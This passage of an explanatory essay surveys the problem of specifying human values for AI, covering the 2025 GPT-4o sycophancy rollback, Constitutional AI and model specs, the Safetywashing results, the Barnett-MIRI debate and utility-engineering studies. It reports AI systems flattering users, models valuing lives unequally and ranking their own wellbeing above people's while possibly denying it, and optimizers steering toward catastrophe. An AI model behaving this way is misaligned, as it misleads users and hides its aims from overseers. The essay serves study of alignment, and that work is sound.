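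OpenAI ran into this problem in practice in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update within days. It explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users in a pre-launch trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no test for flattery, and the company released the update.

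The episode shows why approval ratings are hard to interpret. Someone who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may want flattery or may just have a weakness for it, and the rating is the same in both cases. OpenAI treated the flattery as a fault because it had its own view of a good answer, which did not come from the ratings. The ratings were one cause among several, so the episode does not prove that approval ratings always produce flattery.

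### Whether there is a single target

Better methods for inferring what people want would still leave open whether those wants form a single target. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that human values do not define a unique, static target. People disagree with one another, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and their values change, partly because of the AI systems they use. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also rejects matching humanity's combined preferences. It proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as assistant, and negotiated by the people affected. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, likewise treats whose interests count as a question of governance that engineers cannot settle alone.

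These arguments are convincing against the hope of finding one correct set of values that settles the problem. They are less of an obstacle to training a useful system, because people with different values often agree on rules. Großmann accepts that a fair process for choosing principles is more plausible than a single correct value system, but says the difficulty then lies in defining a fair process. That is true, but it may be progress, because people who disagree about abortion can agree on how to hold a vote.

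The argument for using social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, is that RLHF already combines preferences. A company that trains one reward model on many people's comparisons is using something close to Borda count, even if nobody there chose it. It could instead pick a rule deliberately and explain why. Social choice theory cannot supply a perfect rule. Großmann cites a result by Eckersley that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement, and work by Ge and colleagues showing that standard ways of fitting reward models can violate basic consistency conditions. But a company can use the theory to identify which requirements its rule gives up, though not to decide whose comparisons to collect.

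## Stating values in words and testing what a model has learned

A company can also write down its principles and have a language model apply them. Unlike a fixed formula, the model can try to apply a principle as its writers meant it, much as judges do with laws. How well this works depends on what the model has learned about human values and whether that knowledge affects its behavior.

### From a document to a training signal

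Anthropic trains its model Claude with a method it calls Constitutional AI. During training, Claude critiques and revises its own answers using principles from a document called the constitution, so Anthropic does not rely solely on human feedback (Fortune, 2026). Suppose a user asks about a business plan, and the model praises it although nobody would buy the product. Engineers prompt the model to check its answer against a principle about honesty. The model writes a franker version, and the engineers train it to answer that way from the start.

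Engineers can also use the document to generate comparisons. A model reads two answers to the same question and picks the one that better fits a principle in the document. Engineers then train a reward model on many of these choices, as in RLHF, but with a model instead of human raters.

The score therefore comes from a model's reading of the text. If the judging model mistakes bluntness for honesty, training rewards bluntness. However, the company can revise a principle without paying people to relabel everything, and outsiders can read and criticize it. Marklund and colleagues count rewards derived from a constitution among the proxies their theorem covers. But a model can interpret a short text using everything it has learned about people from its training data. That data would presumably count as part of the designer's message, so it is hard to say whether the message is too short.

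### Room for judgment

*Claude's Constitution* is Anthropic's "final authority" on the character the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic prefers good values and judgment to strict rules. By good values it means care, ethical motivation and the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than a fixed list of correct values. It uses words such as "virtue" because it expects a model trained on human writing to reason with human concepts. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

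Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Claude's constitution consists mostly of broad standards, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. A rule is easy to check but can give a bad result in a case its author didn't foresee. A standard covers such cases by leaving the decision to whoever applies it, in this case the model.

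Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, told Axios in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that Claude may say things that are hard to hear, and that doing so without harshness is a way of caring for someone. This description of care rules out the flattery that ChatGPT's users rewarded with their ratings in 2025, but it doesn't settle whether to tell a grieving parent that an earlier visit to the doctor might have helped. Askell also argues, plausibly, that people across cultures share some ethics, such as a dislike of being manipulated. But people who share that dislike may still disagree about whether a particular advertisement is manipulative.

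OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI sets some firm limits, but when instructions are unclear or don't cover a situation, a model has to infer what the user would want.

Principles can also conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on generated scenarios in which a model has to trade one legitimate principle against another. The models' answers diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. Strong disagreement often indicated a problem in a spec, such as two principles that contradict each other or a passage with several reasonable readings. Not every divergence is a fault, since companies with different specs should sometimes get different answers, but the results show how often a written principle leaves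 the outcome to the model that applies it.

Models may not follow even an exact instruction. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models diagnose patients and separately state how likely each illness was. If missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, a model should diagnose the illness whenever its probability p is above 20% (where 4p > 1 − p). The researchers could therefore infer a model's implicit trade-off from its decisions and stated probabilities. They also let models defer a decision, at a separate cost. The models were fairly consistent, but all of them struggled to describe their own trade-offs accurately or to adopt one that the prompt specified. The researchers changed only the prompt, so training on the trade-off might work better.

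### Knowing what is right and doing it

A model that can apply a principle when asked to judge an answer may still ignore it when acting. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found an early sign of this gap in *Safetywashing*, a paper from Hendrycks's group. They worried that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They combined each chat model's results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% would mean the rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

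| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the researchers cite a correlation of 81.5% between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. By that standard, ETHICS was close to being another test of general capability, but the tests of conduct were not. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable.

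The models are now old, and the correlations don't show that capability caused flattery. Ren and colleagues also caution against assuming that every test of conduct will follow this pattern. Still, the results fit the 2021 paper's remark that moral awareness doesn't necessarily lead to moral action. *Safetywashing* gives the example of sociopaths, who can know what is moral without being inclined to do it.

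### Whether understanding values makes specification easier

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made human values easier to specify than some researchers once feared. He was addressing Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long warned about advanced AI. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre. A genie grants the wish by throwing her out of the building, because the wish left out almost everything the person wanted. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, by contrast, usually does what people mean and gives reasonable answers to moral questions.

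Barnett's claim was about whether people have a function they can use to judge how good an outcome is. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI systems to be unable to understand them. A system that understands values but lies or stays silent would not give people such a function. GPT-4 answers openly, and Barnett thought its judgments were approaching those of an average person. Engineers could therefore soon ask a model whether an outcome is good and use its answer as the objective. Getting a system to pursue that objective would remain a separate problem.

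Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting values into a system's preferences, and complexity mattered because a complicated target is harder to put there than a simple one. As Soares remembered it, the old argument was also that an AI could learn about values from Wikipedia but making it care about them would be difficult. Bensinger asked for a specific way in which good language understanding would help people control a superintelligence.

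Another reply was that a program could also phone a random person and ask what is good, and that nobody thinks this would solve alignment. A defender of Barnett's view answered that the person on the phone would be slow and lack context, while a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

Barnett is right about a large part of specification. Companies use models to score answers against written principles, and in 2021 it was far from obvious that this would work so well. But he defines the problem as finding a function that a system can optimize safely, and his evidence is that GPT-4 handles ordinary questions well. A model that judges ordinary cases correctly may still misjudge the strange ones that a strong optimizer would find. Hendrycks thinks powerful optimizers need superhuman skill at learning values, which is a higher standard than the average person's judgment.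 Barnett thinks this standard is unreasonable and higher than the one in MIRI's essays.

### Values found in models' choices

If models acquire values in training, researchers can try to measure those values instead of assuming that they match the specification. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a set of 500 that included receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked each question with the options in both orders, then fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a number.

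In their version, an outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x in Φ(1), or about 84%, of cases. Fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

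To compare how models value different lives, the researchers fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to outcomes involving N people, then looked for the numbers of people at which two curves have equal utility. For example, if the curve for American lives were ln N and one Japanese life had a utility of 2.3, one Japanese life would be worth about ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. GPT-4o's actual rate was roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Probably nobody at OpenAI specified either preference, and the researchers note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly. The exact rate is sensitive to errors in the utilities. In the hypothetical example, an error of 0.7 in one utility would double or halve the rate.

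Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value learning "remains unsolved" because models may develop utilities that neither copy their training data nor follow a simple reward. They also tried to change a model's utilities. They had a language model simulate a citizens' assembly using profiles from US census data, then trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match the assembly's choices. Its accuracy at predicting the majority's choice rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias fell visibly. Training can therefore move measured preferences toward a chosen target, but no real citizens took part, so the target was only a language model's estimate of what an assembly would want.

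Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that models' choices between outcomes reflect coherent values. If a model chooses outcome A over B, it should also choose an improved version of A over B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ranging from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and 30 other statements. A set of seven passed if the model never became less likely to choose the outcome as it improved. On average, only 59.5% of sets passed across 16 model configurations, although models almost always identified the better of two versions when they compared them directly. Larger models were not reliably more coherent. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1% of the time. Letting either model reason first raised its score by at least 17 percentage points.

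This test is strict because a drop from 50% to 48% between two neighbouring versions fails the whole set. Most sets still followed a rising trend, so the models have some stable preferences. But engineers should be careful about using a fitted utility function to predict choices it was not fitted on.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model's preferences influence its work. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted about 94% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. In the prompt, they promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without seeing the promise.

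Entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit. Urging the models to do well improved the work in 25 of the 28, so they had room to improve. Promising a harmful outcome, however, made the writing worse than promising none. The experiment is good evidence that an outcome a model ranks highly in forced choices need not act as an incentive. It doesn't rule out effects on other behaviour, such as which advice a model gives or which requests it refuses.

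### How close is close enough

No method so far recovers human values exactly, so it matters how bad a small error would be. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach. Each train can go straight or turn. People want both trains to go straight, and the trains crash if both turn. The agent agrees with people about every outcome except the crash.

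| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four outcomes, but it values the crash most. How much this error matters depends on how strongly the agent optimizes. In one of the paper's models, an agent with optimizing power k produces outcome x with probability proportional to p(x)e^(k·g(x)), where p(x) is the outcome's initial probability and g(x) is its value to the agent. If all four outcomes start out equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25% at k = 0, about 31% at k = 1 and about 70% at k = 10, and it approaches 100% as k grows.

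The general theorem concerns a world with a finite number of states, n. People give each state a value from 0 to 1, they don't value all states equally, and they consider none perfect. Training guarantees only that the agent disagrees with people on at most a share β of the states. The theorem states that some agent can pass this test and still bring about the worst state, in the limit of unlimited optimization, if and only if

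β ≥ 1/n.

The agent in the proof shares people's values, except that it gives the worst state a value of 1. To exclude every such agent, training would have to rule out even a single error. Twenty switches have 2^20 settings, so one wrong value in about a million would be too many. If people consider some states perfect, the test can be looser, because a disastrous agent must also disagree with people about all of those states.

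An objective can include all the right values and still be wrong if it weights them incorrectly. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that has the same two goals as its owners, serving meals and satisfying customers, but weights them differently. It could sacrifice customer satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

These theorems show that a disastrous agent could pass the test, but they don't give the probability that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues expect the most natural agents that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They also suggest limiting optimization, for example with quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-rated options instead of always taking the top one. If an agent wrongly gave the highest rating to one disaster among 1,000 options and chose at random from the top 100, it would pick the disaster 1% of the time.

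The AI researcher Katja Grace has argued that learned values would probably go less badly wrong than hand-written ones. In the usual thought experiments, someone writes down what makes a future good and forgets something essential, such as consciousness. Grace compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A model trained on many faces makes smaller errors, and most of the faces it generates look like faces. She expects the same of values learned from many examples of flourishing.

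This is a good reason to doubt that a typical error would resemble the one in the railway table. But a model that generates faces imitates its data, whereas searching for the image that a face detector scores highest may produce a pattern that nobody would recognize as a face. Grace's argument is therefore more convincing for systems that imitate people or optimize mildly than for the unlimited optimizer in the theorem.

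She also questions whether the first error would be permanent. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can keep correcting them, just as laws and social pressure already restrain companies whose goals differ from everyone else's. The outcome then depends on whether correction keeps up with the growth of AI influence. A railway operator could run the agent on a simulated junction, see the crash and correct the wrong value before any real train arrived. Strong optimization would even help by leading the agent straight to the error, if the agent behaved the same way in the simulation as on the real line.
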